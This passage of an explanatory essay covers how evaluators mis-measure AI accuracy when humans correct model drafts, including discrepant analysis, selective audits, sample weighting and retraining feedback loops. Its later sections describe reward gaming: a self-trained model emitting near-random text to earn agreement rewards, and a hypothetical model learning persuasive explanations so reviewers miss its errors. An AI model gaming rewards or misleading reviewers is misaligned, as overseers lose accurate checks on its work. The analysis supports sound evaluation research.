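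| Errors found by both | Different errors found | Estimated total | Estimated to have escaped both | Really escaped both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 (unrelated) | 164 | 200 | 36 | 36 |
| 88 (both find the easy ones) | 142 | 150 | 8 | 58 |
| 44 (each finds different kinds) | 186 | 300 | 114 | 14 |

The middle row is the most dangerous because the reviewers agree more, which leads the insurer to conclude wrongly that they missed almost nothing. This is also the most likely case when both reviewers see the draft, since anchoring makes them more likely to accept the same wrong decisions. Having the second reviewer work without seeing the draft would remove that cause of overlap. The last row could occur if one reviewer focused on dates and the other on exclusions.

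Wrong changes have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Suppose each reviewer also changes 16 correct decisions to wrong ones, and the two reviewers almost never do this to the same letter. An insurer that counted every change as an error would estimate 136 × 126 / 66, or about 260 errors. A third person therefore has to settle the letters that only one reviewer changed. In the first row of the table, that means about 130 letters, or 11 hours at five minutes each.

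Seeded errors and paired reviews can be used to check each other. Suppose the first reviewer finds 88 of the 110 errors that the second reviewer found, and so appears to find 80% of all errors. If the first reviewer catches only 60% of realistic seeded errors, the two reviewers are probably finding the same easy errors, and the true total is closer to 200 than to the 150 estimated from the paired reviews. Neither method detects a misreading that no reviewer or annotator recognizes as an error.

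### What five changes in 1,000 leave open

A low correction count is hard to interpret without a miss rate, as a published audit shows. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 1,000 simulated records of AI agents using software tools. Each record is labeled safe or unsafe, and the unsafe ones are also labeled with the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm.

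Five of the researchers audited every record with its existing labels in view. Two reviewers checked each record, and a third settled any disagreement. The reviewers changed 5 of the 1,000 verdicts, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the verdicts were already fairly stable.

That may be right. Software and a language model had already filtered the records for consistency, and two trained readers per record is more than most companies can afford. But five changes could mean that there were five errors and the reviewers caught them all, or that there were fifty and they caught a tenth. The researchers could have tested this by secretly reversing 50 verdicts before the review. Restoring 45 of them would suggest that the reviewers had also caught most of the real errors, while restoring only 5 would suggest that they had missed most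 of them.

The more detailed labels give a reason for caution. Three annotators independently labelled 50 of the unsafe records, which allows a comparison with the audit:

| Label | Changed in the audit, of 497 unsafe records | Independent labels that differed from the final label, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | 64 (12.9%) | 23 (15.3%) |
| Way the agent failed | 67 (13.5%) | 49 (32.7%) |
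| Resulting harm | 34 (6.8%) | 23 (15.3%) |

When labeling how the agent failed, annotators who chose a label independently disagreed with the final label more than twice as often as auditors changed the existing one. Anchoring could explain this. So could the audit's rule to change a label only if the record did not adequately support it, because an auditor following that rule could keep a label they would not have chosen. The independent annotators may also have made more mistakes because, as Li and colleagues point out, several of the categories are close in meaning.

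No one repeated this comparison for the safe/unsafe verdicts, which the main scores are based on. GPT-5.4's verdicts differed from the final labels on 26.3% of the records. Most of those differences may well be the model's errors, but the audit can't show how many. A fairly small blind check would narrow the range of plausible error rates in the final labels. If annotators who had not seen the verdicts labelled 100 randomly chosen records and matched the final label on every one, an error rate above about 3% would be unlikely, unless the annotators had made the same errors.

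## What happens to the score when only some outputs are reviewed

Careful review takes a lot of work, so evaluators often save it for outputs that look doubtful. They may recheck answers that disagree with the labels, runs that a benchmark scored as failures, or outputs where the model reported low confidence. This finds real mistakes, but it can also push the score in one direction, because nobody looks for the mistakes that would push it the other way.

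### Rechecking only the disagreements

In discrepant analysis, an evaluator scores a model against a set of labels, then has someone recheck only the items where the model and the label disagree. The evaluator corrects any labels found to be wrong and scores the model again.

Suppose one person labels the insurer's 1,000 letters blind and gets 70 wrong, including 10 of the 200 that the model got wrong.

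| | Letters | Rechecked? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 740 | No |
| Both wrong | 10 | No |
| Only the person right | 190 | Yes |
| Only the model right | 60 | Yes |

The model's true accuracy is 80%. It agrees with the person on 750 of 1,000 letters, so it first scores 75%. A perfect adjudicator of the 250 disputes sides with the model on 60, which raises the score to 81%. An adjudicator who tosses a coin sides with the model on about 125, which raises the score to about 87.5%.

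The score can't fall, whoever settles the disputes:

new score = old score + (disputes decided for the model / all outputs)

If an adjudicator rejected all of the model's answers, the score would still be 75%. It could fall only if someone rechecked the 10 letters that both got wrong, and nobody does.

If the adjudicator is perfect, the final score is too high by exactly the share of letters on which the model and the label are both wrong. That share is one point here, so rechecking brought the score closer to the truth. The error is small because the person labelled blind and shared few of the model's mistakes.

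Corrected labels share many more errors with the model. In the earlier example, reviewers who saw the drafts missed 80 of the model's 200 errors and wrongly changed 16 correct decisions, which gave a score of 86.4%. If a perfect adjudicator now checks the 136 changed letters and reverses the 16 bad changes, the number of wrong labels falls from 96 to 80, but the score rises to 88%, further from the model's true accuracy of 80%. An insurer that has a second person check its reviewers' changes must therefore also have someone check drafts that the reviewers accepted.

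### The dispute over medical tests

Microbiologists argued about this method when laboratories began using tests that copy and detect a microbe's genetic material. These tests can find infections that the older reference method, growing the microbe in a culture, misses. Each of those infections counts as a false alarm when the test is scored against the culture.

*Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) describes the usual solution. The laboratory runs further tests on specimens that were positive on the new test but negative on the reference, and reclassifies the patient as infected if they confirm the new result. It then recalculates sensitivity (the share of infected people who test positive) and specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative).

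McAdam (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis*, shows the flaw with a hypothetical evaluation of 1,000 samples. When a coin toss settles 40 disputed results, both sensitivity and specificity improve, even though the toss provides no information about infection.

Made-up numbers can reproduce the effect. Suppose the culture finds 100 infections in 1,000 samples. The new test detects 90 of them and reports 40 others that the culture did not find. Its sensitivity is 90/100, or 90%, and its specificity is 860/900, or 95.6%. Coin flips then "confirm" 20 of the 40. Each confirmation turns a false alarm into a detected infection, so sensitivity rises to 110/120, or 91.7%, and specificity rises to 860/880, or 97.7%. The other 20 still count as false alarms.

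Green and colleagues defend the method under some conditions. They conclude that the bias in specificity is small, while the bias in sensitivity depends on how often the culture gives a false positive. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 people are infected and the culture detects 70% of the infections. The new test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, its errors are unrelated to the culture's, and the further tests are always right.

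| Measure of the new test | True value | Against the culture | After discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 99.0% | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity, if the culture never raises a false alarm | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Sensitivity, if the culture raises a false alarm in 1% of uninfected people | 90.0% | 71.0% | 77.8% |

Discrepant analysis corrects the specificity almost perfectly. In the second row, it makes an accurate sensitivity figure too high, because infections that both tests missed drop out of the calculation. In the last row, the culture wrongly counts about 10 healthy people as infected. The new test correctly gives nearly all of them a negative result, but each of those results is counted as a missed infection. The procedure that Green and colleagues describe never retests these people, because it rechecks only the new test's positive results. The sensitivity still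 rises, but it stays well below the true value.

A method that can only raise a score doesn't always make it too high. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) concludes that the bias is usually upward and that its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests. The share of abnormal specimens also matters, particularly for sensitivity when that share is low.

Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, objects on principle, arguing that a new test must not help define the truth used to judge it. In discrepant analysis, the new test's results determine which reference results are re-examined.

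This objection holds even where the bias is small. To know that it is small, a laboratory must know how accurate the culture is and whether the culture's errors are related to the new test's. A laboratory that knew this could correct the original scores directly. The further tests may also share the new test's weaknesses, and would then confirm some of its false alarms.

The FDA similarly knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even when a reference standard is used to resolve them. Such a check can show which of two methods is right more often, but not by how much. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that researchers typically advise against this practice. McAdam (2001), in *Author's Reply*, called it unacceptable and was surprised at how often people used it.

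Evaluators can still investigate disagreements without changing the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the results of extra tests on disputed samples, but calculates the panel's performance from the original comparison. The insurer could similarly report a score of 75% and add that an adjudicator sided with the model in 60 of 250 disputes.

### DeepFact's experts and their second look

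Leaving the original labels alone is harder to justify when they are poor. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own fields. Each specialist had published peer-reviewed work in the area and chose the three of six reports they felt most confident about.

The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers in the test set of 621 claims. They created 120 of these by introducing an error into a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect. The other 23 are narrow claims that they had confirmed against the cited source. The experts knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, yet they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

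AI verifiers then challenged the labels in three rounds. When a verifier disagreed with the current label, it submitted its verdict and evidence, and an expert decided whether the new case was stronger than the existing one. The verifiers were SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent, and DeepFact-Eval, which the researchers built to search the literature and query documents in detail.

| Round | Challenger | Experts' accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
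|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The experts used their own judgment rather than simply deferring to the verifiers. Huang and colleagues publish a breakdown of the experts' decisions, which matches the totals for the first audit. On 63 hidden claims, either the expert or the verifier was right at first, but not both. The experts accepted 32 of the verifier's 40 right verdicts and rejected 19 of its 23 wrong ones, so they ended up right on 51 of the 63. Always accepting the verifier's verdict would have made them right on 40, and tossing a coin on about 32.

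Auditing every dispute was not essential. In a simulation, auditing a random three quarters of disputes in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, while auditing a quarter gave 76.2%. Huang and colleagues also tried changing a label only when an AI auditor agreed with the expert. This raised accuracy slightly in the second audit and lowered it slightly in the third.

The study's main text doesn't describe a group of experts who rechecked claims without seeing a model's verdict, so the rise from 60.8% to 90.9% could have several causes. The verifiers supplied evidence, but the experts also spent about 50% more time on the claims and knew from the challenges which labels were in doubt. To separate these effects, some experts would have to recheck the same disputed claims with the same extra time but no verdict. Without that comparison, the results show that the whole procedure improved the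 labels, but not how much of the improvement came from the models.

The hidden claims address part of the objection to discrepant analysis. Their answers are fixed in advance, so a mistake that the expert and the verifier share still counts as a mistake. In the published breakdown, both were wrong on 16 hidden claims, and the experts corrected none of them. If both had given the same wrong label, there was no dispute to send to an expert. Later, stronger verifiers could still dispute such labels, and by the end only 13 of the 143 hidden claims had wrong labels.

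But most of the hidden claims are unsupported, unlike the claims whose labels they are meant to test. Someone who called every hidden claim unsupported would be right on 120 of 143, or 84%, which is better than the experts did after the first audit. Only about 27% to 30% of the other claims in the test set can be unsupported, since Huang and colleagues put the share at 27.0% once they exclude the altered sentences. An expert who became more suspicious of everything would do better on the hidden claims and could do worse on the rest. Reporting accuracy separately for altered and true claims would reveal this shift.

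The hidden claims also can't remove the advantage a challenger gains from being scored against labels it helped revise. Suppose the insurer has two models that are each right on 80% of letters, with unrelated errors. An adjudicator settles every disagreement between the first model and the blind labels, so the only errors left in the labels are the 10 that the model shares. The first model then scores 81%. The second scores about 79.4%, because it loses credit for right answers on about 8 of those 10 letters. If the labels had started as corrections of the first model's drafts, with 80 shared errors, the scores would be 88% and about 75%.

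DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 scored 83.4% on the revised test set, while the best outside verifier, GPT-Researcher, scored 69.1%. DeepFact-Eval had challenged the labels in two rounds, whereas GPT-Researcher had not challenged them at all. Huang and colleagues report that no other verifier beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, so its first place doesn't depend on the revised labels, though the size of its lead might. They acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the challengers' reasoning, and plan a new expert audit whenever the updates exceed 5% of the verdicts.

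Elsewhere in the study, the researchers used ordinary discrepant analysis. They tested DeepFact-Eval on older fact-checking benchmarks and examined only the cases where it disagreed with the labels.

| Benchmark | Original score | Score after the recheck | Score if a coin had settled the disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 84.6% | 94.7% | 92.3% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 82.0% | 93.0% | 91.0% |

The last column is a calculation from the original scores. Most of a ten-point rise would have occurred even if the people who rechecked the cases had been guessing, so the rise is weak evidence that the verifier was right. This doesn't mean they were guessing, and on Factcheck-Bench they worked blind, but blinding doesn't help with the labels that nobody rechecked.

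### Audits that examine only failures or only passes

Benchmarks for AI agents and programming have the same problem when auditors select runs by their scores. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks in which software tests decide whether a solution passes, examined tasks that models often failed. This is a sensible way to find tests that reject correct solutions but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones, because models tend to pass tests that are too lenient.

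Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 recorded failures of agents that operate websites and desktop software. They found that 23 of the 150 (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) had been wrongly scored as failures. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task but the benchmark rejected its work. In the other 7 the task itself was broken. One required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

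The share of recorded failures that were wrong ranged from none of 24 on one benchmark to 5 of 23 on two others, though such small samples have wide margins of error. Dong and colleagues say their audit can't estimate how many recorded successes were wrong.

Reviewing only the failures would miss wrongly accepted outputs, which could cancel the correction. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 1,000 tasks. If the benchmark wrongly rejected 10.7% of the 600 failures, as in the audit, correcting them adds 64 passes and raises the score from 40% to 46.4%. But if 16% of the 400 passes were also wrong, removing those 64 would bring the score back to 40%.

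Rechecking only suspicious passes has the opposite effect. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 42 models on up to 233 agent tasks each, 9,218 runs in total. When a judge model gave credit to a run that looked suspicious, for example because the output was empty, a second judge model from another family reviewed the evidence and either upheld the score or set it to zero. The second judge rejected 143 scores, many of them for runs in which the model was stuck in a loop.

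The audit could lower a run's score but not raise it, because nobody rechecked low scores that the first judge might have given unfairly. Of the rejected scores, 124 belonged to models run on the researchers' own hardware and 19 to commercial models accessed online. Based on the numbers of models and tasks, that is about 4.6% of the local models' runs and 0.3% of the commercial ones. The local models' zeros may well have been correct, since the looping occurred only in their runs. But if the first judge also scored some models too low, the audit would leave that bias in the comparison.

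### Reviewing only the outputs the model is unsure about

Organizations can also use the model's stated confidence to choose which outputs to review. Suppose the insurer's model marks 200 of the 1,000 letters as uncertain, and it made the wrong decision on 90 of these and on 110 of the other 800. Staff who review the uncertain letters find errors in 45% of them, compared with 20% in a random selection. If they correct all 90, the share of letters that go out with the right decision rises from 80% to 89%.

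Reviewing only some of the letters is a good way to use limited staff time, but it doesn't measure the model's accuracy. The model scores 91% if the insurer counts every unreviewed decision as right, but 55% if it looks only at the reviewed letters.

The 91% can also rise without the model getting any better. Suppose an updated model makes the same errors but marks only 100 letters as uncertain, 50 of which contain errors. Staff now find 50 errors instead of 90, and the reported accuracy rises to 95%. An overconfident model would look better than a well-calibrated one, and its errors would be more likely to reach customers.

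Reviewing a random sample alongside the uncertain cases avoids this. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 1,220 records of how developers had changed reusable instructions for AI agents. Two of the researchers then audited 318 records, made up of a random sample of 293 and all 35 records with low-confidence labels, 10 of which were already in the random sample.

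Wu and colleagues calculated agreement between the auditors and the model over all 318 records together. Low-confidence records made up 11% of that group but only 3% of the full set, so they had too much influence on the result. The distortion is probably small. If the auditors had accepted 70% of the low-confidence records and 95% of the others, the pooled figure would be 92.2%, slightly below the correct figure of 94.3% for the full set.

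### Weighting a random sample

The distortion has a simple remedy if evaluators know how likely they were to select each output. They weight each error they find by the inverse of that probability:

estimated errors = sum of (1 / probability of selecting the letter), over all the errors found

The insurer reviews every uncertain letter, so each error there counts once. It also reviews a random 100 of the 800 confident letters. Each confident letter had a one-in-eight chance of selection, so each error found in the sample counts as eight. With an error rate of about 14%, the sample should contain about 14 errors.

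| Calculation | Estimated error rate | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count unreviewed letters as right | 90 / 1,000 | 91% |
| Use only the uncertain letters | 90 / 200 | 55% |
| Pool the 300 reviewed letters without weights | 104 / 300 | 65% |
| Weight each error | (90 + 14 × 8) / 1,000 | 80% |

Large weights make the estimate less precise. For these 1,000 letters, chance could move the weighted figure by about 5 points in either direction. If the insurer reviewed 300 letters chosen at random, the margin would be about 4 points, but staff would find only about 60 errors instead of 104. An insurer that mainly wants to prevent wrong letters should review the uncertain ones and add a random sample, though a purely random selection may be better if it only wants to measure accuracy.

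The same method corrects discrepant analysis. The FDA says that evaluators must resolve at least some of the cases on which the two methods agree, and suggests checking all the disagreements plus a random sample of the agreements. It warns that the ordinary formulas give biased results for such a design, a problem known as verification bias. *Dilution testing using rapid diagnostic tests in a HIV diagnostic algorithm* followed a similar principle, giving gold-standard tests to 495 of 2,895 participants and weighting the results by the shares of positive and negative screening results sampled.

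In the example with blind labels, the insurer would recheck all 250 disputes and a random 150 of the 750 agreements. About 2 of the 10 letters that both the model and the person got wrong should appear in the sample. If 2 do, the insurer counts each as 5, because it sampled one-fifth of the agreements. It then subtracts 10 from the 810 decisions that counted as right and gets the true score of 80%. There is about a one in nine chance that the sample contains none of the 10, which would leave the score at 81%. If it found none, the insurer still could not rule out that as many as 13 shared errors remained.

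A random sample is much more useful when the score is based on corrections. Reviewers left 864 letters unchanged, but 80 of them were wrong. A random sample of 144 of the 864 would contain about 13 errors. Each represents 6 errors among the unchanged letters, so accounting for them lowers the inflated score from 88% to about 80%. At five minutes a letter, the extra check takes 12 hours.

Dong and colleagues came close to this design. Two judge models labelled the study's 150 recorded failures. People then reviewed all 74 cases where the models disagreed about the verdict or its cause, plus a random 30 of the 76 where they agreed. For the other 46, the researchers kept the models' shared answer. They could have used the 30 sampled cases to estimate how many of those answers were wrong.

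Weighting corrects for how the insurer selects letters, but not for errors that the people checking the sample miss. If they see the drafts and miss 40% of the errors that the original reviewers missed, the insurer will estimate that there were 48 missed errors instead of 80 and calculate a score of 83%. They should therefore work blind, with disputed and undisputed letters mixed together so that they can't tell where the model and a colleague agreed.

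Finally, every letter needs some chance of selection, and the insurer has to record that chance when it draws the sample. If a supervisor picks letters that "look interesting", nobody knows the probabilities, so weighting can't correct the result. Weighting also can't correct for a type of letter that the insurer never samples, such as letters about small claims that its system approves and sends automatically.

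## What happens when corrected outputs train the next model

An error that no reviewer catches stays in the insurer's records as a correct decision. If the insurer trains its next model on those records, the model learns the error as the right answer. The process runs in a loop:

1. The model drafts a decision on each letter.
2. Reviewers correct the errors they notice.
3. The insurer stores every reviewed decision as the right answer.
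4. The next model trains on most of the stored decisions.
5. The insurer uses the rest of them as a test set.

Some hospitals already retrain models on corrected outputs. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a platform where radiologists label new scans and correct the model's outlines, and the corrected scans go into retraining almost immediately. The guide discourages retraining without human oversight.

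### Three rounds at the insurer

Suppose 140 of every 1,000 letters concern water from overflowing drains, which the policy excludes as flood damage. The first model treats it as storm damage in 80 of the 140 letters and approves those claims. Reviewers find the policy unclear on this point and accept the draft decision in all 140. The model also makes 120 other errors, and the reviewers correct them all. For simplicity, assume they never change a right decision.

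The model made 200 errors, so its true accuracy is 80%, but reviewers changed only 120 decisions, so its measured accuracy is 88%. The store now holds more wrong labels than right ones for drain letters, 80 to 60, so a model trained on it will tend to misread more of these letters. Suppose the misreading spreads to 30 more letters each round, while corrections eliminate 30 of the other errors. Each round brings 1,000 new letters in the same mix, and the insurer scores each model on stored decisions from that model's round that were kept out of training.

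| Round | Errors corrected | Errors missed | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Estimate using round 1's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 80% | 88% | 80% |
| 2 | 90 | 110 | 80% | 91% | 85% |
| 3 | 60 | 140 | 80% | 94% | 90% |

Measured accuracy rises by six points, but true accuracy doesn't change. Keeping the test letters out of training doesn't help, because their labels contain the same misreading.

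The last column shows the result if the insurer measures its reviewers' miss rate once and keeps using it. Reviewers missed 40% of the errors in round 1 but 70% in round 3. They were just as careful in round 3, but more of the remaining errors were of the kind they can't see. The insurer would have to measure the miss rate again for each new model, using that model's errors.

The outcome depends on the assumptions. If the misreading had stayed at 80 letters, true accuracy would have risen to 83% and then 86%, with the measured figure eight points too high throughout. If the first model had misread only 60 of the 140 drain letters, most of the stored labels would have been right, and training would probably have reduced the misreading. Retraining on corrections can therefore improve a model, but the insurer can't tell from its score whether it has. The StalePO translation study found a similar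 gap. When a model imitated old post-edits, its BLEU score rose much more than its pass rate.

### Simulations of the loop in hospitals

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a more dangerous feedback loop using records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays. Their models predicted which patients would die. A doctor who believes a wrong prediction of death might move the patient to palliative care. The patient might then die for lack of treatment, and the hospital's records would make the wrong prediction look correct.

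In each round of the simulation, the model made predictions for a new batch of patients. When it wrongly predicted a death, the researchers changed the patient's label from "survived" to "died", with a probability that represented the doctors' trust in the model. They updated the model with the altered labels, reset its alarm threshold to target a fixed false positive rate, and tested it on other patients whose labels they had not changed.

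When doctors followed every prediction, the model's false positive rate kept rising with the number of updates. In one test, the rate started at 20% and climbed over 50 updates because the corrupted labels had moved the point at which the model predicted death. AUROC stayed about the same because the model's ranking of patients had hardly changed.

Adam and colleagues also compared ways of updating a model. A model trained on the first two years of data and then never updated did worse than one retrained every year on clean labels, but better than one retrained on corrupted labels. They also found that the false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors followed only some of the predictions.

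In a sequel, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) studied what speeds up the decline. At a false positive rate of 20%, large neural networks got worse much faster than a simple statistical model because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the original data stayed in the training set, but a lot if each update discarded older data. The wrong labels were also hard to find afterwards. On a credit-risk dataset, none of the three methods the researchers tried found them more often than chance.

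They compared a model with a 20% false positive rate, half of whose errors never reached the labels, with a model that had a 10% rate and no such protection. About the same number of wrong labels entered the first update in both cases, but the first model declined less. This is probably because random corrections leave right labels on cases similar to the wrong ones, so the training data includes evidence against the model's error. The insurer's reviewers never correct drain letters, so they provide no such protection there.

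Adam and colleagues warn that label errors can make a worsening model seem to improve, as at the insurer, though they don't plot this effect. They also simulated worst cases and used small models. But the hospital's mistakes can be harder to check than the insurer's, because once a patient has died, nobody can find out whether treatment would have saved them. The insurer's mistake doesn't change the policy, so a blind reader can still work out the right decision years later.

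A newer study of a deployed model found a smaller effect. CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about patients at risk of deteriorating since 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented a deterioration, then simulated retraining at a range of prevention rates. Each retraining changed CHARTwatch's AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time.

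In that study, correct predictions caused the damage. If an alert saves a patient, the record shows no deterioration, and the next model learns that similar patients are safe. This effect can also make a good model appear inaccurate. In a simulation in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured performance dropped significantly as treatment prevented more of the predicted harm, although the model's predictions were as good as before. The insurer doesn't face this second problem, because approving a valid claim doesn't make it invalid.

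### Training on a model's own answers

Some developers have tried the loop without people. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a language model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and used its most common answer as the label. They rewarded every attempt that gave this answer, updated the model, and repeated the process with new problems.

At its peak, the model scored about twice as high on other competition problems as it had before training. On two of the three training sets, it roughly matched a model trained on the true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, its performance peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while its reward jumped. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earned the full reward because all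 its attempts agreed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, explain why taking more votes doesn't solve the problem. A majority can be wrong because of chance, or because the model usually gives the wrong answer. For a yes/no question that the model answers correctly with probability *ρ*, they show that

chance that the vote differs from the model's usual answer ≤ e^(−2 × number of votes × (*ρ* − 0.5)²)

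Adding votes makes the majority more likely to match the model's usual answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the model is right 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 25% of the time with 11 votes and about 2% with 101. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those figures rise to about 75% and 98%. Without outside information, a large majority looks equally reliable whether it is right or wrong. The first model misread 57% of the insurer's drain letters, so adding votes would make the majority more likely to be wrong about them.

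According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that training on only the easiest third of the hard problems considerably delayed the collapse.

The same pattern appears with rewards other than voting. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied several rewards calculated from a model's own outputs, including its confidence. Every method raised performance at first and later lowered it. They argue that all of these rewards make a model more likely to give answers it already favoured, so performance improves when the answers it is confident in tend to be right. The starting model affected the timing of the collapse more than the technical settings did.

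Loss of variety is another symptom. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), confidence-based rewards drove output variety towards zero at all three model sizes tested.

Small training sets are an exception. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on a test of 30 problems, its accuracy levelled off without collapsing. They suggest that the model soon settled on one answer per problem, which left nothing to reward or discourage. A study by He and colleagues also found small sets safe, even when all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong.

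Either of two simple changes prevented the collapse on the large set. One was to train on labels from the original model that were fixed before training began, which kept training stable and gave similar results. The other was to stop training in time. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the problems, about 170, with their true answers, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Performance on the other test sets was then close to its best. The insurer could use a small set of blind labels in the same way.

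### When training on model outputs stays stable

Researchers call it model collapse when models trained on earlier models' outputs lose variety and drift away from real data. But training on model outputs doesn't always end this way. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020) reports that models retrained on selected predictions of their own generally did better on new data than models that were never updated. Later work gives several conditions under which such training tends to stay stable:

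- Human data stays in the training set. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) summarizes studies in which even a small reserve of real data helped, and in which adding model outputs to old data worked better than replacing it.
- Model outputs make up a limited share of the data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the safe share depends on the task, and also recommends keeping one model trained on human data unchanged as an anchor.
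- Someone or something selects or corrects the outputs. People, reward models, programs and expert rules have all served this purpose.

*SynthSentry* (2026) qualifies the last condition. Retraining on outputs that people have selected steers a model towards their preferences only when the selection is reliable. If reviewers can't tell a right decision on a drain from a wrong one, their selections provide no signal that would correct the model's reading. Training can be stable without making the model more accurate. In the three-round example, the model's total number of errors never grows and its outputs needn't lose any variety, yet it ends up misreading every drain letter.

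The insurer also can't count its stored decisions as human data just because a person approved them. In round 1, 880 of the 1,000 labels are the model's own answers. Only the 120 changed decisions train the next model to answer differently.

An outside check is most useful when it draws on something other than the model's own judgment. He and colleagues found early evidence that, when checking an answer is easier than producing one, training with such checks can keep improving a model without the collapse. But a separate checker doesn't help much if it learned from the same mistakes. *TRUER* (2026) describes methods that train a checker on majority answers, so the checker can learn wrong answers when the majority is wrong. Its own method trains the checker on separate problems with known answers and then leaves it unchanged.

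Shafayat and colleagues caution that most research on model collapse concerns models that learn to imitate outputs. They consider it an open question how far its findings apply to models trained on rewards.

### When acceptance rate becomes a target

The share of drafts that reviewers accept includes drafts with errors they missed. The insurer may still be tempted to use this share as a goal for its developers, or even as the reward in training, because it is easy to record and usually rises when a model improves.

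Suppose the insurer wants to raise acceptance from 88% to 92%. Developers could eliminate 40 of the 120 errors that reviewers catch, which would raise true accuracy from 80% to 84%. Or the model could explain its wrong decisions so convincingly that reviewers miss 40 more of them. Acceptance would also reach 92%, but true accuracy would remain at 80%.

As long as nobody is trying to raise the acceptance rate, the second outcome would be an accident. Once the rate is used as a reward, training favours whatever raises it, including confident wording and citations that look relevant. Earlier studies suggest that both can make errors harder for people to catch. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

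In the extreme case of the self-trained mathematics model, agreement among its answers was a good sign of correctness until training had rewarded agreement for long enough. The comparison has limits, because human reviewers would notice if every customer got the same letter. A model trained for acceptance is more likely to end up making errors that look reasonable, which are harder to notice than a complete collapse.

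Targets can also affect reviewers, who have a reason to let doubtful decisions pass if managers praise teams whose drafts need few changes. The insurer can still use the acceptance rate to plan how many reviewers it needs, but to reward accuracy, it should use blind labels from people who gain nothing from a high score.

### Breaking the loop

The most important safeguard is a test set of blind labels that the insurer never uses for training. With 200 randomly chosen letters from each round, the insurer would measure accuracy of about 80% every time, give or take 5.5 points, while the estimate based on corrections rose to 94%. The insurer should use a separate set to decide when to stop training, because repeatedly choosing the version that scores best on one set makes that score too high. The annotators also have to read the drain clause correctly. If they find it as unclear as the reviewers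 do, someone who knows what the policy is meant to cover must decide what the clause means.

The insurer's record of each review should also include which model wrote the draft. If someone discovers the misreading after round 3, staff will need that information to distinguish the model's labels from those that people gave independently. They can then find all 420 drain letters and recheck the decisions that reviewers accepted, 330 of which are wrong.

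A record also lets the insurer leave suspect labels out of training. In both of Adam and colleagues' papers, the most effective remedy was to drop every new case in which the model had predicted death, since only those labels could be corrupt. If the insurer dropped every decision that reviewers accepted, it would lose most of its data and keep mainly the letters that the model got wrong. It could instead drop accepted decisions only on clauses where reviewers miss many seeded errors.

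Finally, the insurer should replace some of the stored labels with fresh blind ones in every round. In round 1, a random 140 of the 1,000 letters would include about 20 on drains, 11 of them with wrong labels. Correcting those 11 would leave the drain letters with 71 right labels and 69 wrong ones, a narrow majority for the correct reading. If the insurer waited until after round 3, it would have to relabel about 1,100 of its 3,000 letters to get the same result. With two annotators under the blind protocol, that would take roughly 200 hours instead of 25.

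Fresh labels are harder to get in medicine. Seeing a prediction may bias doctors' opinions, so Adam and colleagues suggest recording their judgement before and after they see it for a random fraction of patients.

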